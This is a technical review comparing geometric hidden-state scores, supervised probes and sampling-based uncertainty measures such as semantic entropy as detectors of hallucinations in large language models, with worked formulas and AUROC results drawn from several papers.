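# Training-Free Geometric Scores, Supervised Probes and Sampling-Based Uncertainty Compared as Hallucination Detectors

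## The three kinds of detector and how they are compared

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. This procedure does not check whether the text is true, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Researchers call such output a hallucination. The term covers wrong answers, such as a mistaken birth year, and statements that the source text does not support, such as a figure in a summary that is not in the article. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call the first kind factuality hallucinations and the second faithfulness hallucinations.

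A hallucination detector gives each answer a risk score, which an operator can use to withhold the answer or send it to a person for checking. Research has concentrated on three families. Training-free geometric scores apply a fixed formula to the vectors that the model computes internally while it processes an answer. Supervised probes are small classifiers trained on the same vectors, using answers labelled right or wrong. Sampling-based methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. These categories are not strict, because one prominent geometric score also needs repeated sampling, and some classifiers need no right-or-wrong labels.

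### Hidden states

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer adds to that vector the output of attention, which mixes in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The vector a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B, a small open model common in this literature, has 32 layers and so produces 32 hidden states for every token.

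Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole answer. Many detectors use that hidden state alone, while others average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. There is also no standard choice of layer, and the choice can change a detector's accuracy a good deal.

Hidden states are available only to someone who can run the model, which rules out models offered solely through a web interface. For those models, a researcher can feed the finished answer into a second, open model and take the hidden states from there. Feeding prewritten text through a model is called teacher forcing. Because the second model did not write the answer, experiments must test whether its hidden states carry the same information about the answer's errors.

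### Geometric scores: EigenScore and the Hidden Score

In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) expected a model to give much the same answer each time if it has the relevant fact, and scattered answers if it doesn't. Their EigenScore measures the scatter among hidden states instead of words.

The procedure begins with K answers to one question, which the model generates with some randomness switched on; Chen and colleagues use ten. For each answer they take the hidden state of the last token in the middle layer as the answer's embedding, a single vector that stands for the whole text. From each embedding they subtract the average of its own coordinates. They then compute the dot product of every pair of embeddings and arrange the results in a K-by-K table, Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the squared length of each embedding, and the other entries grow as two embeddings point in more similar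 directions. The score is

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI)

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant, 0.001 in their experiments. The determinant of Σ is the squared volume of the box that the K embeddings span. Embeddings that all point the same way span a nearly flat box with almost no volume, and embeddings that point in different directions span a roomy one. Since a determinant is also the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, EigenScore equals the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, which gives it its name.

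For example, if two answers have embeddings of length one after centring and a similarity (dot product) of 0.99, the diagonal entries of Σ + αI are 1.001 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.99. The determinant is 1.001² − 0.99² = 0.0219, and the score is half its natural logarithm, −3.82 / 2 = −1.91. If the similarity is only 0.2, the determinant is 1.001² − 0.2² = 0.962 and the score is −0.02. The disagreeing pair gets the higher score and hence the higher risk. The constant α keeps the score finite when the embeddings are identical, since the determinant would otherwise be zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. With α, two identical embeddings score −3.11.

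Chen and colleagues justify the determinant with differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities, which for a Gaussian distribution equals ½ log det Σ plus a constant. The correspondence is loose, because the covariance Σ measures spread around the average answer, whereas their centring step subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates and leaves the average answer in place. The score also depends on the lengths of the embeddings. If the pair with similarity 0.99 had length ten instead of one, its score would rise from −1.91 to 2.65, well above that of the disagreeing pair at unit length. Real hidden states do not have unit length, so EigenScore reflects both how much the answers differ and how large the vectors are.

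The full method in *INSIDE* also uses feature clipping. Some models repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, which measures of scatter cannot detect. To make such repetition less likely, Chen and colleagues clip extreme values in the model's penultimate layer while it generates. For each coordinate, they keep a running store of values from 3,000 tokens and truncate any value in the top or bottom 0.2 per cent.

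Later studies sometimes change the method but keep its name. Kang and colleagues leave out the clipping. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, uses the last layer instead of the middle one, averages over the answer's tokens, and draws five samples instead of ten. It also uses base-10 logarithms, which only rescale the score. The change of layer is more likely to affect detection, since Chen and colleagues found markedly worse detection with embeddings from the final layers than with those near the middle.

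EigenScore needs several answers. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, apply the same determinant to the tokens of a single one. They run the prompt and the answer through the model once and collect the hidden states of all m tokens at one layer as the columns of a matrix H. Their Hidden Score is

Hidden Score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ log σᵢ

where the σᵢ are the singular values of H, which describe how far the columns stretch in each independent direction. Dividing by m removes the direct dependence on length. The formula has no centring step and no α. Two tokens with unit-length hidden states and a similarity of 0.99 would score −1.96, close to EigenScore's −1.91 for two answers with the same geometry. A passage whose score reaches a chosen threshold counts as hallucinated.

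The two scores use the same algebra but need different justifications. Scatter among ten answers to one question is evidence that the model has no settled answer, whereas the words of one sentence normally scatter because they mean different things. Sriramanan and colleagues instead hypothesize that a model's internal representations are sensitive to non-factual content and that this sensitivity shows in the spread of the tokens. Whether it does, and in which direction, has to be tested on data.

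The Hidden Score also includes the prompt's tokens. The determinant is a product of one factor per token, the squared distance from that token's hidden state to the space spanned by the hidden states of earlier tokens. Because hidden states never depend on later tokens, the prompt contributes the same amount to every answer to the same question. Its contribution varies between questions, and with a 400-token prompt and a 20-token answer, it supplies 400 of the 420 factors. A long source document in the prompt can therefore outweigh the answer's contribution to the score.

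*LLM-Check* also defines an Attention Score, which appears beside the Hidden Score in many later tables. It is the log-determinant of the attention maps, the matrices of weights that record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Because these matrices are triangular, the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of their diagonal entries. The score needs no training and only a single pass, but it is computed from attention weights rather than hidden states.

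### Sampling and semantic entropy

Sampling-based methods also start from several answers to one question, but they compare the texts. The simplest version averages the word overlap between every pair of answers. It misses agreement between answers that are worded differently, such as "Paris" and "It's the French capital", which mean the same thing but share no words. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to address this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it into a general detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

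The method sorts the sampled answers into groups that mean the same thing. To decide whether two answers belong together, it uses an entailment model, a separate classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Two answers share a group only if each implies the other. Every group c then receives a probability p(c), the combined weight of its members, and the score is the entropy of these probabilities:

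Semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If five samples fall into groups of three, one and one, and each sample has equal weight, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is then 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.95 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five with different meanings would score log 5, about 1.61. Equal weights are a simplification, since Li and colleagues weight each sample by the likelihood the model assigned to it and use equal weights where likelihoods are missing.

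Kang and colleagues print a different formula under the same name. It takes the plain average of −log p(c) over the groups, without weighting each group by its probability, and gives 1.24 for the same five samples. The two formulas can also rank questions in opposite orders. The entropy formula gives 0.50 to a question whose five samples split four to one and 0.67 to one whose samples split three to two, so the three-to-two question looks riskier. The averaged formula gives them 0.92 and 0.71, so the four-to-one question looks riskier, because its group of one sample counts as much as its group of four. Results for "semantic entropy" from different codebases are comparable only if the formula matches.

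A measure of disagreement cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. If all five samples give the same wrong date, semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, the subset of hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as incorrect. EigenScore also misses repeated errors, a problem that feature clipping is meant to reduce.

Semantic entropy and EigenScore also give a correct answer and an incorrect answer to the same question the same score, because both are computed from the whole set of samples. Sriramanan and colleagues criticize EigenScore for this and call it detection at the population level. Other sampling methods avoid the problem. SelfCheckGPT, for instance, checks each sentence of a particular answer against additional samples.

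### Probes

A probe replaces the fixed formula with one that a researcher fits to examples. The simplest is the logistic probe. The researcher collects answers from the model, labels each as right or wrong, and stores one hidden state h per answer, always from the same layer and token position. Logistic regression then finds a weight for every coordinate of h, together with a constant b, such that

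p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones. For a new answer the probe needs only one weighted sum. If w·h + b is 1.2, the estimated probability of error is 0.77; if it is −1.2, the estimate is 0.23. The hidden state is a by-product of generating the answer, so the extra computation is slight.

The standard example is SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023. It keeps the same input and output but replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which lets it draw a curved boundary between right and wrong. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on short true and false sentences about cities, animals, chemical elements and similar subjects. Sriramanan and colleagues cite the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." Later studies generally keep the architecture and change the training data. Li and colleagues, for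 example, trained a network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, on labelled answers that the tested model had generated.

A probe has thousands of weights to fit, so it can use any feature that separates right from wrong answers in its training set, including features that don't separate them in other data, such as a topic on which the model happens to do badly. Kang and colleagues therefore list transfer to other domains and other models among the main difficulties of supervised methods, and regard training-free methods as generally more robust when the data change. This argument is based on how the methods work, and transfer tests are needed to confirm it.

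The semantic entropy probe, which Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts semantic entropy instead of whether an answer is correct. For each training question, the researcher samples several answers, computes their semantic entropy and labels it high or low. A logistic probe then learns to predict that label from a single hidden state. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, and the fitted probe estimates from one forward pass what would otherwise take several samples. However, even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give a low score to an error that the model repeats every time.

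Li and colleagues list semantic entropy as the training signal for their version of the probe, but the implementation they describe fits a logistic regression to labels of correct and hallucinated answers. The results they report under this name are therefore for an ordinary supervised probe.

### Labels and samples are separate requirements

Hallucination detectors differ in whether they need labelled answers and whether they need extra samples for every new question. Papers often confuse these two properties when they contrast "training-free" methods with "supervised" ones and treat the training-free methods as needing fewer resources. EigenScore needs no labels, but it can't score an answer until the model has answered the question several times. A supervised probe needs someone to label a training set once, after which scoring each answer takes almost no compute. The Hidden Score needs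 neither labels nor extra samples. Neither does perplexity, a common baseline, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer.

| Method | Right-or-wrong labels | Extra samples for each new question | Fitted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | no | yes | no |
| Semantic entropy | no | yes | no |
| Hidden Score | no | no | no |
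| Perplexity | no | no | no |
| Logistic probe, SAPLMA | yes | no | yes |
| Semantic entropy probe | no | no | yes, to the entropy of sampled answers |
| HaloScope | no | no | yes, to unlabelled answers |
| CCS | no | no | yes, to contrasting pairs |

Published classifications differ partly because some count the samples needed to fit a detector and others count only those needed to use it afterwards. The semantic entropy probe needs multiple samples only during fitting. Kang and colleagues class it as a method that needs multiple samples, while Li and colleagues class it as one that does not.

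HaloScope and CCS fall between the families because each fits a classifier to hidden states without right-or-wrong labels. HaloScope starts with a pool of unlabelled answers, some true and some false. It finds the few directions along which their embeddings vary most and scores each answer by the size of its projection onto those directions. This first step is itself a geometric score, and it assumes that hallucinated answers vary more and so dominate those directions. HaloScope then provisionally labels answers above a cutoff "hallucinated" and the rest "truthful", and trains an ordinary classifier on these labels. If the assumption fails on a dataset, the classifier learns from wrong labels.

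CCS, short for contrast-consistent search, works on pairs. For each item it takes the hidden states of two contrasting versions, one that affirms the answer and one that denies it, and the probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₀ and p₁. The two probabilities ought to add up to one, and they ought not to sit at a half each. Training minimises the average of

min(p₀, p₁)² + (p₀ − (1 − p₁))²

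A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, while an undecided pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. A probe that outputs 1 and 0 and a probe that outputs 0 and 1 both have a loss of zero, so the objective does not determine which end of the scale means "true", and this has to be set another way.

In practice that something is often a set of labels. Li and colleagues use labels to orient CCS and to choose HaloScope's number of directions, the sign of its score and its cutoff. In the same benchmark, they train MIND with full supervision, although it too was designed to train without labels, because its original way of producing training examples did not suit the wider range of tasks. Training-free scores can also depend on labels in ways that are easy to miss. Sriramanan and colleagues report Hidden Score results from layer 20 for one model and layer 15 for another,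 and picking a layer by how well it separates labelled answers is a small amount of supervised fitting.

### Judging answers and computing AUROC

To compare detectors, a researcher collects answers, judges each one right or wrong, and checks whether the wrong ones tend to get higher detector scores. Studies differ in how they judge answers. Chen and colleagues count an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer exceeds 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and relates its length to the lengths of the texts. This rule can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. "The capital is Paris" scores 0.4 against the reference "Paris" and counts as wrong, while "in the spring of 1921" scores 0.8 against "in the spring of 1912" and counts as right. As a cross-check, Chen and colleagues also compare sentence embeddings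 of the answer and the reference, and require a similarity above 0.9.

Sriramanan and colleagues object to ROUGE-L because an answer can include several hallucinated words without its score changing much, and they use human annotations in most of their tests. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with the references and label it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and they drop the abstentions. A detector's measured accuracy depends on these labels as much as on its own scores.

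The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers falsely flagged as the cutoff is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half.

Suppose a detector scores five answers. The two wrong ones get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right ones, and the one at 0.4 outranks all but the right answer at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that scored at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.

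AUROC suits comparisons between families because it uses only the order of the scores. It therefore doesn't matter that EigenScore can be negative or positive while a probe's output stays between 0 and 1. AUROC also does not shift systematically with the share of wrong answers in the test set. Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on that share. If hallucinations are the class to be detected, random scoring gives an area roughly equal to their share of the test set. Another alternative, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as those scored riskiest are discarded, on a scale where 0 matches random rejection and 1 matches a perfect ordering.

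Because AUROC is insensitive to scale, it does not provide the threshold a detector needs to flag answers. In the five-answer example, a threshold of 0.35 catches both wrong answers and also flags one right answer. Subtracting 1 from all five scores leaves their order and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged, but the old threshold then flags nothing. Such shifts can arise between datasets. If every hidden state doubled in length, every EigenScore would rise by about 1.39 (twice the logarithm of 2, ignoring the small effect of α), but the ranking would hardly change.

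Finding a threshold normally takes labelled answers. When Chen and colleagues report plain accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they choose the cutoff that maximises √(TPR × (1 − FPR)), where TPR is the share of wrong answers caught and FPR is the share of right answers falsely flagged. Computing either share requires labels, so the accuracy figures for a training-free score depend on them even though the score itself does not. The standard supervised methods for turning raw scores into probabilities also need labels. A logistic probe already outputs an estimated probability, though that estimate can be badly off on new data.

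Similar AUROCs can also hide large differences in performance at the strict thresholds a practical alarm would need. Sriramanan and colleagues therefore report the share of hallucinations caught when only 5 per cent of truthful passages are wrongly flagged. On one dataset, their Attention Score had nearly the same AUROC with two models, 0.723 and 0.717, but at that false-alarm rate it caught 15 per cent of hallucinations with one model and 25 per cent with the other.

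## Comparisons published by the inventors of training-free scores

The inventors of a new detector are usually the first to compare it with older ones. They choose the datasets, run the rival methods and decide which settings to tune, so a rival they left out or ran in a weak form matters as much as the results they report. Four papers from 2024 to 2026 cover the best-known training-free geometric scores on short factual answers, longer passages and step-by-step reasoning. One point of AUROC means 0.01.

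### Short factual answers

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on four question-answering datasets. CoQA (7,983 questions) and SQuAD (5,928) supply a passage that contains the answer. For Natural Questions (3,610) and TriviaQA (9,960), the model has no such passage and must rely on what it learned in training. The models were LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, all from 2022 or 2023, so the results describe older models.

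The main comparison tested EigenScore against perplexity, length-normalised entropy, lexical similarity and the energy score. Length-normalised entropy averages the negative log-probability per token over all ten samples, and lexical similarity averages the word overlap between samples. The energy score, which came from image classification, did worst in every column and is not in the table below. Correctness here is judged by embedding similarity.

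| Model | Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| | Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
| | Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| | EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |
| LLaMA-13B | Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.591 | 0.735 | 0.847 |
| | Length-normalised entropy | 0.688 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.834 |
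| | Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.829 |
| | EigenScore | 0.795 | 0.838 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| OPT-6.7B | Perplexity | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.826 |
| | Length-normalised entropy | 0.614 | 0.655 | 0.740 | 0.798 |
| | Lexical similarity | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.782 |
| | EigenScore | 0.765 | 0.817 | 0.779 | 0.803 |

EigenScore scores up to 5.6 points higher than lexical similarity on CoQA and up to 8.9 points higher on SQuAD. On Natural Questions it beats the next-best method by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, and on TriviaQA perplexity scores highest with all three models. Chen and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to the fact that most answers are one or two words long, so averaging token probabilities loses little information.

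Part of the lead comes from feature clipping, which the main comparison applies only to EigenScore. Clipping also helps the other sampling methods. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, it raises lexical similarity from 0.748 to 0.766, which cuts EigenScore's lead over it from 5.6 points to 3.8. On Natural Questions, the lead falls from 2.7 points to 1.7.

The rule for judging whether an answer is correct matters about as much. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, EigenScore leads lexical similarity by 0.6 points when a correct answer needs a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, by 4.2 points when it needs a score above 0.7, and by 6.9 points under exact match, the strictest rule.

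One of their examples shows a kind of error that no measure of disagreement can catch. When asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" every time, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −2.63, the same as for a question that the model answered correctly in every sample. The four other scores listed for the Stanley Cup question also failed to detect the error.

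### Longer passages

Sriramanan and colleagues worked with passages instead of short answers. Their main test uses 334 passages from FAVA, a dataset in which people marked the errors in text written by language models. Half the passages contain at least one error and count as hallucinated. All scores in the next table come from Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | AUROC | Hallucinations caught at 5% false alarms |
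|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.723 | 15.0% |
| EigenScore | 0.590 | 13.2% |
| Hidden Score | 0.584 | 12.0% |
| Highest token entropy in any window | 0.569 | 3.0% |
| Average token entropy | 0.538 | 3.0% |
| Llama-2 fine-tuned to mark errors | 0.533 | – |
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 3.6% |
| Asking the model whether the passage is true | 0.503 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.501 | – |

The whole advantage comes from the Attention Score, which does not use hidden states. The Hidden Score does no better than EigenScore. The 0.6-point difference between them is well within sampling error, since the standard error of an AUROC near 0.58 is about three points with 167 passages of each kind. The results are similar with Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, where the Hidden Score reaches 0.582 and 0.571, more than ten points below the Attention Score in each case.

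The comparison put both sampling-based methods, EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT, at a disadvantage. The extra samples came from GPT-3, whose hidden states are not public, so EigenScore had to use Llama-2-7B's hidden states for text that another model had written. For SelfCheckGPT, Llama-2 also replaced GPT-3 as the judge of whether the samples supported the passage, and Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that the results were far worse than those SelfCheckGPT's inventors had reported with GPT-3. Sriramanan and colleagues' own scores come from whichever of the 32 layers did best on the test passages, which could inflate the results. This risk is greater for the Attention Score, because its accuracy varies widely between layers while the Hidden Score's is stable. Sriramanan and colleagues also found that as few as five pairs of passages reproduce the general trend across layers, so choosing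 a layer takes few labels.

The SelfCheckGPT detector does even worse on the SelfCheckGPT dataset, which contains 1,908 sentences from biographies that GPT-3 wrote. With Llama-2, the Attention Score has an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.800, against 0.728 for SelfCheckGPT. Random scoring would get about 0.730, because 1,392 of the sentences contain hallucinations, so SelfCheckGPT performs at chance level here. With Llama-3, SelfCheckGPT's area rises to 0.751, and the Attention Score's stays at 0.800. The table for this dataset has no entry for the Hidden Score.

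When the FAVA passages are split by type of error, the Hidden Score beats the Attention Score on passages with invented concepts, where it reaches 0.805, and on passages with wrong names or other entities, where it reaches 0.679. On subjective statements it drops to 0.563, against 0.671 for the Attention Score. These results again use the best layer for each type, and the invented group has only 120 passages, but they suggest that the two scores differ in which errors they detect and that a single average hides this difference.

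The ranking reversed on 250 pairs of passages where a language model had inserted mistakes into correct text. With Llama-2, the Hidden Score fell to 0.514, while the windowed token entropy reached 0.770 and the Attention Score 0.696. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that inserting errors changes the probability of the whole text, which would favour measures based on token probabilities. A test on edited text may therefore be a poor measure of how well a score detects errors that a model makes by itself.

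The comparison on RAGTruth, a collection of human-annotated summaries, includes no rival detector from outside the paper. The Hidden and Attention Scores reach 0.541 and 0.542 on Llama-2-7B's own summaries, barely above perplexity's 0.537. They average 0.572 and 0.583 when Llama-2-7B processes summaries written by four other models.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Multi-step answers are harder for sampling methods to assess, because two correct solutions can use different steps. Two groups designed scores for this case that need only one answer.

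Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, follow an answer through the layers of the model. At each layer they average the hidden states of the answer's tokens into one vector, which gives a chain from h₀ at the input to h_L at the last layer. Every step in the chain has a length M_l, the distance between neighbouring vectors, and an angle A_l between them. With Qwen2-7B, correct answers tended to have longer steps and smaller angles, relative to the total distance and angle from start to end. The first score, CoE-R, subtracts one from the other:

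CoE-R = (1/L) Σ [M_l / M(h₀, h_L) − A_l / A(h₀, h_L)]

The second, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow of length M_l pointing in direction A_l, and is the length of the average arrow. Arrows of length 3 and 4 have an average of length 3.5 if they point the same way and 3.04 if they are 60 degrees apart. A high value of either score indicates a correct answer. Adding the same amount to every angle changes CoE-R but not CoE-C, because rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the length of their average.

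The test covered seven models, from Llama-2-7B to Qwen2-72B, and six datasets in four subject areas, with exact match deciding which answers were right. Ten rivals took part, none of which needs labels. The averages over the seven models are:

| Subject area | CoE-R | CoE-C | EigenScore | Best of the ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.479 | 0.661 (token entropy) |
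| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.519 | 0.552 (token entropy) |
| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.525 | 0.561 (agreement across altered prompts) |
| Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.593 | 0.593 (EigenScore) |

The lead of seven to nine points is consistent across subjects, but the averages hide one failure by CoE-R. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, it scores 0.384, so it ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not, while CoE-C scores 0.772. Detecting such a reversal requires labelled answers. Combining length and angle also helps less than one would expect from the formulas. The combination beat both of its components in 14 of 16 settings, but on mathematics with Llama-3-8B, step length alone reached 0.745, above CoE-C at 0.731 and CoE-R at 0.725.

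EigenScore performs far worse on mathematics than on short answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor embeddings of mathematical text. Another possible explanation is that two derivations can differ a good deal, which raises EigenScore, and still reach the same number.

The second group borrowed from out-of-distribution detection, the task of detecting when an image classifier receives a picture of something that was not in its training data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each step of text generation as classification, with the vocabulary's tokens as the classes. The model's final layer has a weight vector w for each token and multiplies it by the hidden state z to get the token's logit, the number used to compute its probability. This lets them apply two older image-classification scores, NCI and fDBD,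 to text. NCI measures how closely z points towards the top token's weight vector. fDBD measures how far z would have to move before another token became the top one.

Both originally require the average hidden state over the training data, which nobody can compute for a large language model. Liu and colleagues substitute the point at which the logits differ least across the vocabulary. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose final layer adds no constant to the logits, that point is zero, and the scores simplify to

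NCI = logit(top) / ‖z‖

fDBD = average over other tokens c of [logit(top) − logit(c)] / (‖w_top − w_c‖ × ‖z‖)

Suppose the top token's logit exceeds another's by 6, their weight vectors are 2 apart, and the hidden state has length 60. The contribution to the score is 6 / (2 × 60) = 0.05. If the logits differed by only 1, it would be about 0.008. The final score is the average over all tokens in the answer, and a low score indicates a likely error. In this form, the scores closely resemble perplexity, since they start from the same logits and differ mainly in dividing by vector lengths.

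The test used CommonsenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) and AQuA (254 multiple-choice algebra questions). Each sampling method used three samples. The fDBD figures below use an average over the whole vocabulary, so they involve no tuning.

| Score | Llama-3.2-3B: CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B: CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
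| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| CoE-C | 0.588 | 0.607 | 0.626 | 0.669 | 0.755 | 0.720 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.629 | 0.737 | 0.715 | 0.606 | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |

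fDBD beats every older method in all six columns, including some that the table omits, but by only 1.0 to 3.5 points. On AQuA, with 254 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about three points. Restricting fDBD to the likeliest alternative tokens adds about a point at most, and choosing how many requires labels. With the larger Qwen-3-32B, fDBD still led perplexity on all three datasets, by 4 to 11 points, although only scores based on token probabilities served as rivals there.

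The claim that the scores are strong on reasoning is reasonable because they lead consistently, but the lead is narrow. Liu and colleagues add that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. This is consistent with the EigenScore tests, in which plain perplexity did well on TriviaQA.

Their table also serves as an outside test of Chain-of-Embedding, with less favourable results. CoE-C beats perplexity on all three datasets with Qwen-2.5-7B but does worse than perplexity on all three with Llama-3.2-3B. CoE-R scores between 0.456 and 0.501 with the Llama model, no better than guessing.

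### Semantic entropy as a rival

Semantic entropy is the best-known sampling method, but the inventors of geometric scores have hardly tested it. Chen and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison and include it only in an appendix, on CoQA. EigenScore beats it there by 5.8 to 13.1 points, depending on the model and the rule for judging answers. But they copied the figures for semantic entropy from an earlier paper by Jinhao Duan and colleagues, and it is hard to be sure that those figures rest on the same labels as their own. For OPT-6.7B, EigenScore has the same AUROC in both comparisons when answers are judged by ROUGE-L, but 0.765 in one and 0.719 in the other when they are judged by embedding similarity. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

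Sriramanan and colleagues did not run semantic entropy. They say it takes too much computation for real-time use and point out that it scores a set of answers instead of a particular one. They also argue indirectly that their scores are better, because semantic entropy resembles two variants of SelfCheckGPT that did worse than the prompting variant in the original SelfCheckGPT paper, and their scores beat the prompting variant. But the prompting variant scored only 0.501 in their tests, so it was not working as a detector there. Beating it therefore does not show that their scores would beat the other two variants or semantic entropy.

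The test by Liu and colleagues is the only one of the four in which the inventors appear to have run semantic entropy on their own data. Semantic entropy scores lower than even lexical similarity in all six columns, but it was computed from only three samples. With equal weights, the entropy of three answers can only be 0 if all agree, 0.64 if two agree, or 1.10 if none do, so many questions tie. Liu and colleagues also tried five and ten samples, but only for SelfCheckGPT on AQuA, where the extra samples made no real difference (0.660, 0.655 and 0.665).

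How the answers are grouped may matter more. Two correct solutions with different steps may fail the mutual-implication test and end up in separate groups. When the answer is a number or a letter, a simple alternative is to group samples by the final answer alone. None of the listed rival methods does this, so the results are stronger evidence against comparing whole derivations than against sampling itself.

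### Supervised probes as rivals

The comparisons with trained classifiers are even more limited. Two papers use ITI (inference-time intervention), which trains 1,024 linear classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads. Chen and colleagues quote its best published accuracy on TruthfulQA, 83.3 per cent. EigenScore reached 76.7 per cent with five prompts drawn from the same dataset and 81.3 per cent with fifty. Chen and colleagues describe 81.3 per cent as comparable to ITI's result and note that ITI had the advantage of being trained on TruthfulQA.

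Wang and colleagues measured AUROC with Llama-3-8B and found a wider gap on the same dataset, 0.835 for ITI against 0.747 for CoE-C. MIND, a probe trained on Wikipedia text, scored 0.745. On three sets of mathematics and science problems, ITI and MIND scored between 0.440 and 0.513, below the two trajectory scores, which ranged from 0.605 to 0.752. The comparison included no probe trained on such problems, so it supports using trajectory scores when no labels are available for the task, but it doesn't show whether they would outperform a probe trained on task labels.

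Sriramanan and colleagues trained classifiers on the same kind of passages they tested. The classifiers using hidden states from layers 20 and 30 reached 0.558 and 0.565, slightly below the Hidden Score and far below the Attention Score. The test set took about 100 passages, leaving little more than 200 to train a classifier with several thousand inputs. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute the poor result to the variety of errors in FAVA, but a shortage of training examples would explain it equally well.

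### Which comparisons are missing

| Paper | Semantic entropy | Other sampling methods | Supervised probe | Other geometric scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CoQA only, copied figures | lexical similarity, length-normalised entropy, SelfCheckGPT | ITI on TruthfulQA, copied accuracy | none |
| Sriramanan and colleagues | not run | SelfCheckGPT | classifiers trained on about 200 passages | EigenScore |
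| Wang and colleagues | not among the ten main rivals | length-normalised entropy, agreement across altered prompts | ITI and MIND, trained on factual errors | EigenScore |
| Liu and colleagues | three samples | lexical similarity, SelfCheckGPT | none | CoE-R and CoE-C |

In the four papers, the best new score beat token probabilities and simple measures of agreement on most of the datasets chosen. The papers cannot establish that a geometric formula matches sampling-based uncertainty or supervised probes, because no row contains both a well-resourced test of semantic entropy and a probe trained on many labelled answers from the same task.

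Chaining results from different papers cannot fill in the missing comparisons either. EigenScore beat semantic entropy on CoQA and CoE-C beat EigenScore on mathematics, but CoE-C does not consistently beat semantic entropy. In the table by Liu and colleagues, semantic entropy beats CoE-C on all three datasets with the Llama model and loses on all three with the Qwen model.

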